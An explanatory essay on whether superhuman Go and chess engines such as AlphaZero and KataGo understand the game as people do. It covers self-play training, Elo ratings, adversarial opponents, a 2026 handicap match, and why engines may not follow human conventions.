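# Does superhuman play at a game show that an AI understands the game as people do?

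## How Go and chess engines learn, and the rules they learn under

Go and chess are board games for two players, with no dice and no hidden information. An engine is a program that plays such a game. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) reports that experts at the time thought play of that standard was at least ten years away. Engines have improved a great deal since, and no human comes close to them in ordinary play.

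One finding more than any other has made people doubt that an engine which outplays every professional must understand whatever the professionals understand. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. It wins most of its games against KataGo but loses to human amateurs. How much this shows about understanding depends on what the engine learned and which rules it learned from.

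### Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones do not move once they are down. The object is to end the game controlling more of the board than the opponent.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. An empty point next to a group is a liberty. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes all its stones off the board.

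It follows that a group with two one-point eyes is safe for good, a fact central to Go though the rules don't state it. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. If a surrounded group has a single one-point eye, the opponent can play there, fill the last liberty and capture the whole group. If it has two, the opponent would have to fill both at once, because a stone played into only one would have no liberties of its own. The strictest form of safety is being pass-alive, which means the opponent could not capture the group even if its owner passed on every turn.

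Some captures would let the players retake a single stone from each other forever. The ko rule forbids a player from recapturing immediately if that would restore the previous position, so the player has to move elsewhere first. Some rulesets have a broader rule, superko, which forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row normally end the play. The players then score the game under one of two systems. Under territory scoring, they count the empty points they have surrounded and adjust for captured stones. Under area scoring, they count the empty points they have surrounded plus the points their living stones occupy. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* classifies the Japanese rules as territory scoring and most others as area scoring. White also receives a few points, called komi, for moving second.

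Territory scoring and area scoring nearly always produce the same winner, but they treat some late moves differently. Adding a stone inside one's own territory lowers a player's score by one point under territory scoring and leaves it unchanged under area scoring.

### How a game of Go ends

People usually stop playing a game of Go once they agree on what the score would be if they continued, according to teaching notes from the University of Alberta. At that point, the board usually still holds some dead stones, which are stones that could not avoid capture if the game went on.

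The concise rules of the American Go Association, AGA (1991), turn this habit into a procedure. After two passes, the players try to agree on the status of every group and remove those they agree are dead. If they disagree, they resume play. If they pass twice more and still cannot agree, every stone left on the board counts as alive. The Japanese rules rely more on the players. The Nihon Kiin (1989), Japan's Go association, asks for the rules to be applied in a spirit of "good sense and mutual trust". Territory scoring makes this reliance hard to avoid, since players who had to capture every dead stone would lose a point for many of the moves it took.

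Agreeing on which stones are dead is the clearest example in Go of a convention, a practice that players share beyond the rules for moving. It works because both players can already see what would happen if they played on.

A program that plays millions of games against itself needs a definite result for each one, but it has no opponent with whom to agree on which stones are dead. Computer Go therefore relies on mechanical rules, most often the Tromp–Taylor rules, which score the final board by treating every stone on it as alive. Territory scoring can also be made mechanical, with some effort. KataGo's published rules add two clean-up phases after the players pass, and each move in the second phase earns a compensating point, so an engine can capture dead stones without losing points. The stated purpose is to let programs finish a game by ordinary moves alone, with no outside judge.

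### Chess

Chess is easier to explain than Go because its endings need less interpretation. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that leaves the opponent without a legal move.

Castling is the only chess move that involves two pieces of the same side. The king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed. A player can't castle if the king or that rook has already moved, if any square between them is occupied, or if the king is on, would cross or would land on a square under attack.

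A chess game can end in a draw in several ways. In stalemate, the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack. In a dead position, no series of legal moves could produce checkmate for either side. Players may also agree to a draw. The laws of the international federation, FIDE (2022), let a player claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Without a claim, the game is drawn automatically when the position occurs for the fifth time or each side has made 75 such moves.

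The chess an engine learns can differ slightly from the chess people play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero. The program learned under rules that made the third repetition and the 50-move limit automatic draws, and it had no way to offer a draw. These differences show that an engine learns under whatever rules its programmers wrote into the training code.

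### Learning by self-play

AlphaZero started from random play, with the rules but no human games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. AlphaZero became the model for most of the engines whose behaviour is in dispute.

The program has two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position $s$ and outputs $(\mathbf{p}, v)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each possible move and $v$ estimates the result as a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Researchers often speak of a policy network and a value network, although in AlphaZero and its successors one network produces both outputs.

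Tree search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. AlphaZero does this selectively. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down a tree of continuations until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the new value into every position on the path. At each fork the search has to pick a branch. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the formula that KataGo uses, which picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

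$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated after that move, $P(c)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried.

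Suppose the search has made 100 simulations from an invented position. Move A has an average value of 0.10, a policy probability of 0.5 and 80 simulations, which give it a score of about 0.17. Move B has an average value of zero, a policy probability of 0.2 and only 4 simulations, but it scores 0.44, so the search tries B next. An untried move with a policy probability of 0.001 would get a bonus of only 0.011, and the search could leave it unexamined for thousands of simulations.

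How much an engine searches is usually measured in visits, the number of positions it examines for each move. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, then chose a move with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it. It played both sides this way. Random noise in the policy ensured that it also tried unexpected moves. At the end of each game, the rules determined the result $z$, which was −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

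Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search's probabilities for the moves. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result of the game. The second pulls the policy towards the moves the search preferred. (The third only keeps the parameters small.) Since the search usually finds better moves than the raw policy, a network that copies the search improves, and a better network then guides a better search. AlphaZero went round this loop for 21 million games of Go and 44 million of chess.

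Silver and colleagues list the ways AlphaZero uses the rules of a game. The program uses them to work out the position after each simulated move, to detect the end of a game and to score it. The rules also shape the network's inputs and outputs. For instance, one input records whether castling is still legal. AlphaZero's only other knowledge of the game was the grid shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a cap on the length of games. The value output therefore predicts who will win under this ruleset in a game between players like AlphaZero. The correct prediction for the same board may be different under another scoring rule.

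Several public engines follow the same method. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication for Go, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. An online project trained Leela Zero, another Go replication, over several years on many computers. Leela Chess Zero applies the method to chess. It also began with random self-play, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes a value output that covers win, draw and loss, rather than the single number AlphaZero uses.

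Wu built KataGo, the engine at the centre of the Go evidence. It overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation. Part of the gain came from training the network to predict the final score and the final owner of every point on the board, as well as the game's result. The result is a single noisy bit, and if an engine loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't identify which corner. The extra predictions tie the error signal to the area the network misjudged.

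Another part came from searching less on most turns. Wu ran a full search on only a quarter of the turns, at first with 600 simulations and later with 1,000, and a much shorter search on the rest. KataGo therefore finished more games and had more results to learn from, while the policy still learned only from the full searches. Its self-play used Tromp–Taylor rules with one change, so that players did not have to capture stones inside pass-alive territory. It also varied the rules on ko, suicide and komi at random.

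### The network with search and without it

An engine can play without search by taking a move from the policy network. It is weaker this way, but still very strong. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's best network of the time, without search, as competitive with top professionals in one passage and as comparable to a top-100 European player in another. The second standard is lower, and well short of superhuman. They estimate that the same network, with a search of 4,096 visits, is already much stronger than the best human players.

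Playing with search also differs in kind from playing without it. An engine that searches tries out moves under the real rules and gets an exact result whenever a line reaches the end of the game, so it can discover that a move it first favored is bad. Without search, the engine uses the rules only to exclude illegal moves. Any looking ahead has to happen within a single pass through the network, and the chosen move is in effect a guess at what a search would have chosen. A blunder by the network alone may disappear at a few hundred visits, so a report that an engine failed a test means little without the number of visits it had.

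More visits do not correct every error, however. The search mainly explores moves to which the policy network assigns high probability, and it evaluates most positions with the value network. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over many positions tends to cancel the network's errors, which is plausible when some evaluations are too high and others too low. But if the value network misjudges a group of stones in the same direction in every position where the group appears, averaging will not remove the error.

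### Stockfish and networks that imitate

The chess engine Stockfish instead uses alpha–beta search, which assumes that each side will choose its best reply and skips any branch that provably cannot change the outcome. The 2016 version scored positions with a weighted sum of human-designed features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with 80 thousand for AlphaZero.

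That description is now out of date in one respect. Stockfish 16.1 removed the handcrafted evaluation, and a small, fast neural network scores the positions instead. The search is still enormous, at more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to the notes for Stockfish 18. The latest major version, Stockfish 19, came out in 2026 with a revised network. So when Stockfish finds a brilliant move, it does so largely through explicit calculation under the exact rules, whereas Leela Chess Zero's policy network, when it finds the same move without search, relies on patterns stored in the network. The same move is therefore evidence of different things in the two cases.

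Networks can also learn by imitating other players' recorded games. DeepChess, which Silver and colleagues mention among AlphaZero's predecessors, learned to compare positions from a database of human expert games. With alpha–beta search, it reached a strong grandmaster level. A network that learns to predict human moves will pick up human habits as well as skill. In Go, those habits would include passing while dead stones are still on the board, because players do so in the recorded games.

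A self-play engine has no such source, so any agreement with human practice has to come from the rules and its own games. Silver and colleagues looked at the twelve most common openings in an online database of human chess games. AlphaZero had discovered all twelve and played them frequently in training, without having seen a human game. Something in chess itself seems to lead both kinds of player to the same moves. There may be nothing similar to lead an engine to a practice that rests on an agreement between people.

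A report that an engine wins under ruleset R covers a particular network, using a particular number of search visits, against particular opponents, in games where R determines the winner. What can we infer from this about how the engine understands the game?

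## What playing strength measures, and what understanding would require

The answer depends on what playing strength measures and what would count as understanding. Strength is easier to define because it is based on game results, which can be converted into a number by a standard method.

### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the system that chess federations use to rate players. Go players and engine developers use versions of it too. Each player has a rating, and the score that player A can expect against player B depends only on the difference between their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

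$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so in a game without draws $E_A$ is A's chance of winning. It is 50% when the ratings are equal, 91% when A leads by 400 points and 99% when A leads by 800. After each game the system adds $K(S-E_A)$ to A's rating, where $S$ is the actual score and $K$ is a constant. If $K$ is 20, beating an equally rated player earns 10 points and beating someone rated 400 points higher earns about 18.

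The formula also works in reverse, from results to ratings:

$$R_B - R_A = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{1-E_A}{E_A}$$

Suppose a player wins 3.5% of its games against a strong engine. The odds against it are about 27.6 to 1, so its Elo rating should be about 576 points below the engine's (400 times the base-10 logarithm of 27.6). If the engine is far above every human, the player could still rank with strong professionals.

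A rating measures a player's strength only relative to the opponents it was earned against. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any predicted game result. An engine's rating also depends on how much it searches, so KataGo with 4,096 visits and KataGo without search count as different players for rating purposes.

When an engine wins every game against people, the formula gives an infinite rating gap, and we can conclude only that the true gap is large. Handicap games avoid this problem by giving the weaker side a head start, so that both sides win some of the time.

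### Why one number can fail

Elo's formula works only if rating gaps add up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 points above C, then A has to be 400 points above C. The rules of a game don't guarantee that results will fit this pattern. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. Taken alone, each result implies a rating gap of about 382 points. The gaps from A to B to C and back to A should add up to zero, but these add up to about 1,145. If all three play each other equally often, each wins half its games, so the system gives them the same rating and predicts an even contest in every pairing, which is off by 40 percentage points each time.

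The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary also won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, an engine it wasn't trained against. If we arbitrarily rate ELF OpenGo at 4,000 points, that result puts the adversary at 3,424. An amateur rated 2,000 on the same scale should then beat the adversary about once in 3,600 games, but amateurs beat it far more often than that.

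A rating reflects a player's average results against its usual opponents. Hardly any of KataGo's usual opponents play like the adversary, so a weakness that only such an opponent exposes has almost no effect on KataGo's rating.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The best recent measurement of the gap between people and engines is a three-game match in July 2026, in which Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one. He played Black with a two-stone handicap, so he had two stones on the board before White's first move instead of the usual one. Frank Lantz, in *go lives*, calls this a slight advantage, roughly equal to one extra move at the start.

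However, one move at the start of a game of Go is worth a lot. According to ITHome's *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Faces KataGo Again* (2026), Shin began the second game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. Such percentages normally come from an engine and estimate the chances in a game between two players as strong as that engine, not how often a person would win from the same position.

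The time limits favoured Shin as well. He had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move throughout. The Yangcheng Evening News reported in *Korean Professional Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo* (2026) that KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and that the organisers did not let it compute during Shin's turns. In the second game, KataGo could have used at most about 50 minutes, while Shin used roughly four hours. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match, says the time advantage and the handicap were designed to give the two sides roughly equal chances.

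Shin lost the first game, on 17 July. KataGo made an unexpected move early, and Shin's estimated chance of winning began to fall after move 70. By move 102 KataGo was ahead, and Shin resigned after 245 moves.

In the second game Shin set out to leave KataGo less room. He steered one corner into a very long standard sequence, which had filled almost a quarter of the board by move 53. His estimated chance of winning was still 99%. At move 160 he cut off a large white group in the centre. This increased his lead from 6 points to 8 but also complicated the position, so his estimated chance dipped to 98%. It later fell as low as 89%. Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

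The third game was calmer. Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026) reports that Shin avoided fights and secured territory, as he had said he would. An attack he began at move 80 gave him a large area of influence from the top side to the centre, and he turned it into points. He won by 11.5 points in 221 moves, according to Cheon's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Final Game against KataGo* (2026).

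Players avoided fights for a practical reason. When an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent has to assume the engine has already found a good continuation. The Yangcheng Evening News suggests that strong players can keep a handicap lead only by avoiding such fights where possible.

Shin seems to have won through ordinary good play, without using any known exploit. He started each game about 18.5 points ahead and finished the two he won ahead by 4.5 and 11.5. So KataGo gained about 14 points on him in one win and 7 in the other, too few to overcome his head start. In a successful exploit, the engine usually loses a huge group suddenly, after treating it as safe. In the second game, Shin did play the "flying dagger", a long corner sequence that engines handled badly until developers trained them on it. But he can't have been relying on a large opening mistake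 by KataGo, because his lead had shrunk to 6 points by move 160.

The result is limited evidence of strength because the match had only three games. A player with probability $p$ of winning each game wins a best-of-three match with probability $p^2(3-2p)$, so even a player with a 30% chance in each game would win the match about 22% of the time. Still, the result surprised people. According to Guancha, most of the Go world would have counted a single win as a success for Shin. The Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Can't stop AI in Go* that Lee Sedol has said he lost to AI even with a two-stone handicap.

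In an interview with Kim (2026), published as *Shin Jin-seo: "Not a Win over AI"*, Shin said that he did not think he had beaten AI, and that games without a handicap were still too hard for people. But he had gained confidence that the gap could be narrowed. The match therefore supports the view that KataGo is stronger than any human, and it suggests that the gap, at these time limits, may be about two stones.

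### Superhuman on average

The world's best player needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by playing well. People had already beaten it by copying the tricks of trained adversaries, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, and they could do this without being anywhere near as good at Go. A PC Gamer headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, did not mention the handicap and could leave readers thinking that people had never beaten KataGo before.

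Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation FAR AI and worked on the adversary, told Scientific American in 2024 that his team had "started saying 'typically superhuman'". Wu, KataGo's creator, called strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The difference is easy to write down. If $p(a,b)$ is the probability that engine $a$ beats opponent $b$, and $w_b$ is the share of its games that it plays against $b$, then its average performance and its worst-case performance are

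$$\sum_b w_b\,p(a,b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_b\, p(a,b).$$

Ratings and matches estimate the average. Trained adversaries push towards the minimum.

It would be unfair, though, to expect an engine to do well against every possible opponent. Under rules that forbid endless repetition and a komi that rules out ties, one colour can in theory force a win in Go. A perfect player with that colour would beat any engine every time, and no one would conclude that the engine failed to understand Go. The adversary is interesting because it generally plays badly. Repeatedly losing to a much worse player suggests that the engine has missed something specific, perhaps something basic, and not just that it has more to learn, as a loss to a better player would show.

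KataGo's results can fairly be described as "superhuman on average", but that description fits two quite different accounts of the engine. KataGo may understand Go and have a gap in its knowledge, as any player might. Or its skill may consist of judgements that work in the positions strong players usually reach, without a general grasp of the game. Playing strength alone can't settle which account is right, so we need to say what understanding would involve.

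### Is playing well enough?

One view is that understanding a game is nothing more than playing it well. In their 1958 paper *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. The view is plausible partly because we also judge people's understanding by their results and moves. A teacher who wants to know whether a student understands a position asks the student to play it.

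The usual reply is that a player could produce the right moves without understanding the game. In his 1999 essay *I Married a Computer*, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who receives strings of symbols, looks each one up in a book and passes back the symbols that the book prescribes. The symbols stand for chess positions and moves, so the man plays good chess without knowing that he is playing a game.

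Chess endgame tablebases are close to the rule book in Searle's Chinese room. They store the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, so a program that consults one plays those positions perfectly. Few people would say the tablebase understands the endgame.

The comparison is limited because a full-sized Go board has about $2\times10^{170}$ legal positions, and AlphaZero's 21 million training games can have contained only a few billion. Almost every position after the opening is new to it, so its network must have learned something more general than a list of positions. Success in a game this large is therefore some evidence of understanding, and better evidence than success in a seven-piece ending. It is weaker evidence about positions that strong players never reach, because an engine can win nearly all its games without judging those positions correctly.

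Professionals who study with engines draw a similar distinction about themselves. Speaking of people who receive answers from AI, the Go master Lee Chang-ho said, "Seeing the correct move is different from understanding the process behind it," at a discussion reported in UNIST's *Beyond the Answer*. A player who has memorised an engine's move in one position may not know what to do if a single stone is moved. That suggests testing understanding by a more demanding standard, which is whether a player can still find a good move when the situation changes.

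### A model that can serve other purposes

The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues developed this standard in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), which distinguishes recognising patterns from building a model. A system that recognises patterns learns which action tends to go with which input. A model represents how things work, so a system can use it to explain what happened, imagine what might have happened, or plan for a new goal.

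Lake and colleagues' main example is Frostbite, an old video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The neural network they discuss had almost 500 times as much practice as the human tester and still scored far lower. They then list other goals that a person who had learned the game could take on at once, such as getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible, or beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. A person would not have to relearn the game for each goal, because the same knowledge of how it works serves all of them. Lake and colleagues make a similar point about Go, where people can adapt to boards of a different size or shape.

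The Frostbite goals have counterparts in Go. A teacher can play to lose by one point, or leave a weakness on purpose to see whether the student finds it. An engine whose network has learned only to choose winning moves has no obvious way to follow an instruction to do either.

An engine with tree search contains a model of the game, because its code works out the exact position after every move. A programmer could change the rules or the goal in that code in an afternoon, and the search would follow the new rules, but the network would still evaluate positions by the old ones. Whether such an engine "has a model of Go" depends on whether we mean the whole program or only the trained network.

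### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a different standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published in 2019. His subject was intelligence, not understanding, but his argument applies directly to game-playing engines. Skill at a single task, he argued, tells us little, because developers can buy almost any level of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it starts with into new skills. Leaving out several weights and averages, his measure grows with

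$$\frac{\text{difficulty of the generalisation}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Self-play engines do badly by this standard. Someone who played five games of Go a day for thirty years would play about 55,000 games, and AlphaZero played nearly 400 times as many. But people already know about shapes, counting and opponents before they see a Go board, and their teachers pass on centuries of other people's experience. AlphaZero began with the rules and random moves. Chollet's denominator includes prior knowledge to account for this difference, although nobody has a good way of measuring how much of it a Go professional has.

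A more basic doubt is that efficiency describes how a player learned, and a slow learner may still understand a subject well in the end. Chollet's standard is more useful for predicting how much practice a player will need to learn something new. An engine that needed millions of games to learn Go may well need a great many more to learn a changed version, while a person would need an explanation and a few practice games.

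### Different kinds of understanding

The standards discussed so far use human understanding as the benchmark. In *The Debate over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding. They write mainly about language models, but they mention AlphaZero as a system that seems to bring an "alien" form of intuition to chess. They argue that researchers should study the strengths and limits of each kind, and that different kinds may suit different problems.

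This idea is attractive for Go. Engines have changed how professionals play, and Shin, who prepared for the match by studying with engines, told Kim that AI is something to understand, not to imitate. That advice would be odd if KataGo's moves were only lucky guesses.

The idea that an engine has its own kind of understanding can be used to explain away any result. If an engine misjudges a position that a beginner would get right, someone can always say that its kind of understanding doesn't cover such positions. The idea is useful only if its proponents say in advance what that understanding includes, so that a test could show them to be wrong. Even if well supported, it would answer only half of the question in the title, since an alien understanding of Go is by definition not the one people have.

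### People have blind spots too

One objection is that human experts would fail many of the same tests. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, a 2008 study by Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet, supports this. The researchers gave strong chess players positions with two solutions, one familiar and one shorter but less familiar. Many players found the familiar solution and then missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares relevant to the idea they already had.

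Experts can also cope badly with new rules. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg's 1989 chapter *Expertise and Intelligent Thinking* reports an experiment in which people played bridge with altered rules. Changing which player started each round hurt the experts more than the novices, at least at first. The experts' habits depended on the old rule, but no one concluded from their difficulty that they had never understood bridge.

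People who think human understanding is different usually reply that humans recover from such failures. A professional who loses to a strange trick can work out what went wrong, or have a friend explain it in one sentence, and will probably not lose to it ten times in a row. The network in an engine like KataGo doesn't change between games unless someone retrains it. The weaknesses also seem to differ in kind. The bridge experts and chess players made mistakes in hard or unfamiliar tasks, whereas a game engine can be many times better than an amateur and still lose to a plan that the amateur would anticipate.

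This reply is convincing about recovery but less so about weaknesses, because nobody has ever searched for human weaknesses in the same way. Researchers could train an opponent against KataGo for millions of games, while KataGo never learned from its losses. The same search against a copy of Shin Jin-seo that could not learn might turn up something embarrassing. Most Go players would probably bet that a weak amateur could not exploit it, but this is a guess, and there is no way to run the experiment. The objection does establish that an engine's failure means little until we know how people do on the same task.

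### Four tests

None of these standards can settle the question alone, but together they suggest four things to look at.

If playing well is evidence of understanding only in the kinds of position that an engine meets, the next step is to test it in positions that are legal but rare. The rules stay the same, so a player who understands why a group with two eyes is safe should be able to apply this to a group of any shape. The number of visits matters here too, because the strongest evidence against understanding is a failure that persists through a long search in a position ordinary players find easy.

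The standards of Lake and Chollet both suggest testing how an engine handles a changed rule. Researchers can measure how well it plays without further training (zero-shot), or let it train and count the games it needs to adapt. The zero-shot test can easily be unfair, because a person is told the new rule before playing, while a network with no input for that rule can't be told. Its failure would show that its knowledge is tied to the old rules, but not that it would have ignored an explanation.

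Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestion raises the question of what an engine's knowledge consists of. Researchers can look inside a network for concepts that human players use, such as king safety. Finding one is not enough to show understanding, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its moves. A missing concept wouldn't prove that the engine lacks understanding either, since it might rely on another that works as well or better. This test is therefore better at showing whether an engine understands the game *as people do* than whether it understands the game at all.

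**Conventions.** A player could pass the other three tests and still be very strange to play with. To agree on which stones are dead, a player must understand the board and be willing to act on what the other player can be expected to know. An engine might fail because it can't tell which stones are dead, or because it doesn't act on that judgement as a human would. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so an engine of this kind could judge every stone correctly and still fail in the second way. A fair test has to check the judgement and the behaviour separately.

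## The argument that training under one ruleset gives no reason to follow human conventions

A strong self-play engine could fail the test on conventions because of how it learned, however well it judges a position. The argument for expecting this goes as follows:

1. Self-play training adjusts an engine to get the best expected result under some ruleset R.
2. Some conventions never change the result under R, so an engine that follows such a convention does exactly as well as one that ignores it.
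3. Training therefore gives the engine no signal about the convention, for or against.
4. The engine has no other way to learn the convention, because it has never seen people play.
5. If the engine follows the convention anyway, this is either an accident or the work of its designers.

The expected result of an engine that chooses its moves by a policy $\pi$ is

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{g}P(g\mid\pi)\,z_R(g)$$

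where the sum covers every possible game $g$, $P(g\mid\pi)$ is the probability of that game, and $z_R(g)$ is its result under R, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Suppose an engine can make a polite move or a rude one, and wins 90% of the time after either. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, each move has an expected result of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the engine makes the polite move with probability $q$, its expected result is $0.8q+0.8(1-q)=0.8$, whatever $q$ is. If the polite move won only 89% of the time, the expected result would be $0.8-0.02q$, and training would push $q$ towards zero.

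AlphaZero and its successors train the policy to copy the search instead of maximising $J_R$ directly, but the outcome is much the same. Wu notes that when all moves have equal value, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the probabilities the policy already gave them. If the network gives the polite move a probability of 70%, it is therefore trained towards about 70% again, apart from random noise.

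Near the end of a game, for example, passing and playing on often lead to the same score, so the score gives an engine no reason to stop. In KataGo's training, Wu added a tiny bias towards passing in such cases to finish games sooner.

The argument doesn't cover advice about how to win. Training tests such advice, because following it affects the result, so an engine that departs from it may have found a better move. For example, Go players have a saying that stones on the second line from the edge bring only defeat, but DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes a game in which AlphaGo played six stones along that line and gained a winning advantage.

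### Rules that almost always agree

A related problem arises when a rule affects the result only rarely. Suppose two ways of evaluating positions agree on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the positions in training. Their average training losses differ by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference on a single position. For AlphaZero's squared error, $\Delta$ is 4, so if they disagree on one position in a million, their average losses differ by at most 0.000004. KataGo's main run produced about 241 million training positions, and at that rate only about 241 of them would help distinguish the two evaluations.

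KataGo's developer ran into this difficulty when drafting Japanese-style rules for self-play. The forum post *KataGo planned rules* (2019) reports that in test runs the engine learned the basics but seemed to have trouble with rare cases. One was the rule that players get no points for empty space in a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones.

KataGo's rules page gives another example. Around the start of 2021, the developers corrected the rules for a position called double ko death to match the Japanese ruling. They warn that networks trained under the old rules may still misjudge the position, even in the updated program.

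The same reasoning applies to concepts. A network could learn a way of counting liberties that works on ordinary groups but fails on rare ones, and ordinary games would rarely expose the error.

Designers can reduce the problem by making rare positions more common in training. Wu gave one side extra moves at the start of 5% of KataGo's games, and in another 5% he had the engine choose an opening move from a handful picked at random. But this helps only with the kinds of position that designers think to include or that arise by chance.

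### Slack moves

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin, in the first game of their match. Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* cites DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as saying that AlphaGo was not as interested in winning by large margins. Commentators had already noticed AlphaGo giving up points for no apparent reason in its 2016 match with Lee Sedol. Irpan (2016) explained that a game-playing AI tries to maximise its chance of victory, regardless of the margin.

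Moves that give away points without endangering the win are often called slack. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace them to the win-or-lose reward. They model a player's chance of winning as

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+x)}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the player's expected lead in points, $\beta$ reflects how certain that lead is, and $x$ is a number of bonus points. Take $\beta=1$ and no bonus. A 12-point lead gives a 99.9994% chance of winning, and a 10-point lead gives 99.9955%. A move that wastes two points therefore costs 0.004 percentage points, which is easily lost in the errors of a network's estimate. If the engine instead imagines that it has to give its opponent 10 points, the two chances become 88% and 50%, and the waste is obvious.

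Morandin and colleagues built an engine, SAI, that can use imaginary points in this way. They report that it makes fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero.

Sometimes an engine has to choose between a safer win and a bigger one. Suppose move A gives a 99% chance of winning by half a point, move B gives a 97% chance of winning by 20, and either move loses by half a point when it fails. An engine rewarded only for winning, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, chooses A because its expected reward is 0.98, against 0.94 for B.

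KataGo's search adds a term for the score. For a final margin of $x$ points, its total utility is

$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $b$ is the width of the board, $x_0$ is the margin that the network predicts when the search begins, and $c$ sets the importance of the score. Wu used $c=0.4$ for most of the main training run. The table takes $x_0$ to be 10, treats each margin as certain, and adds a gamble, move C.

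| Move | Win or loss only | Points only | KataGo's utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: 99% chance of winning by ½ | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| B: 97% chance of winning by 20 | 0.94 | 19.4 | 1.06 |
| C: 30% chance of winning by 40, otherwise loses by 10 | −0.40 | 5.0 | −0.47 |

KataGo's utility favours move B, and on these figures it would still favour B if B's chance of winning were as low as about 89%, so the score term does more than break ties. But the arctangent flattens out for large margins, which stops KataGo from risking a likely win on move C.

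An engine that counted only points would prefer C to A, although C usually loses. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) predicted that a reward of this kind would weaken play. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training a version of Leela Zero on points alone, on a 9×9 board. A strong amateur beat it in 14 of 15 games. Several times it lost from a balanced position because it pushed for a larger margin instead of settling for a narrow win.

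Human players also play safe when they are ahead, but giving away points for nothing looks odd to them. KataGo gives away fewer points this way because Wu added the score term, partly to make the engine more useful for analysing people's games. This resemblance to human play therefore came from a design choice, as the argument predicts.

### Resigning, draws and special positions

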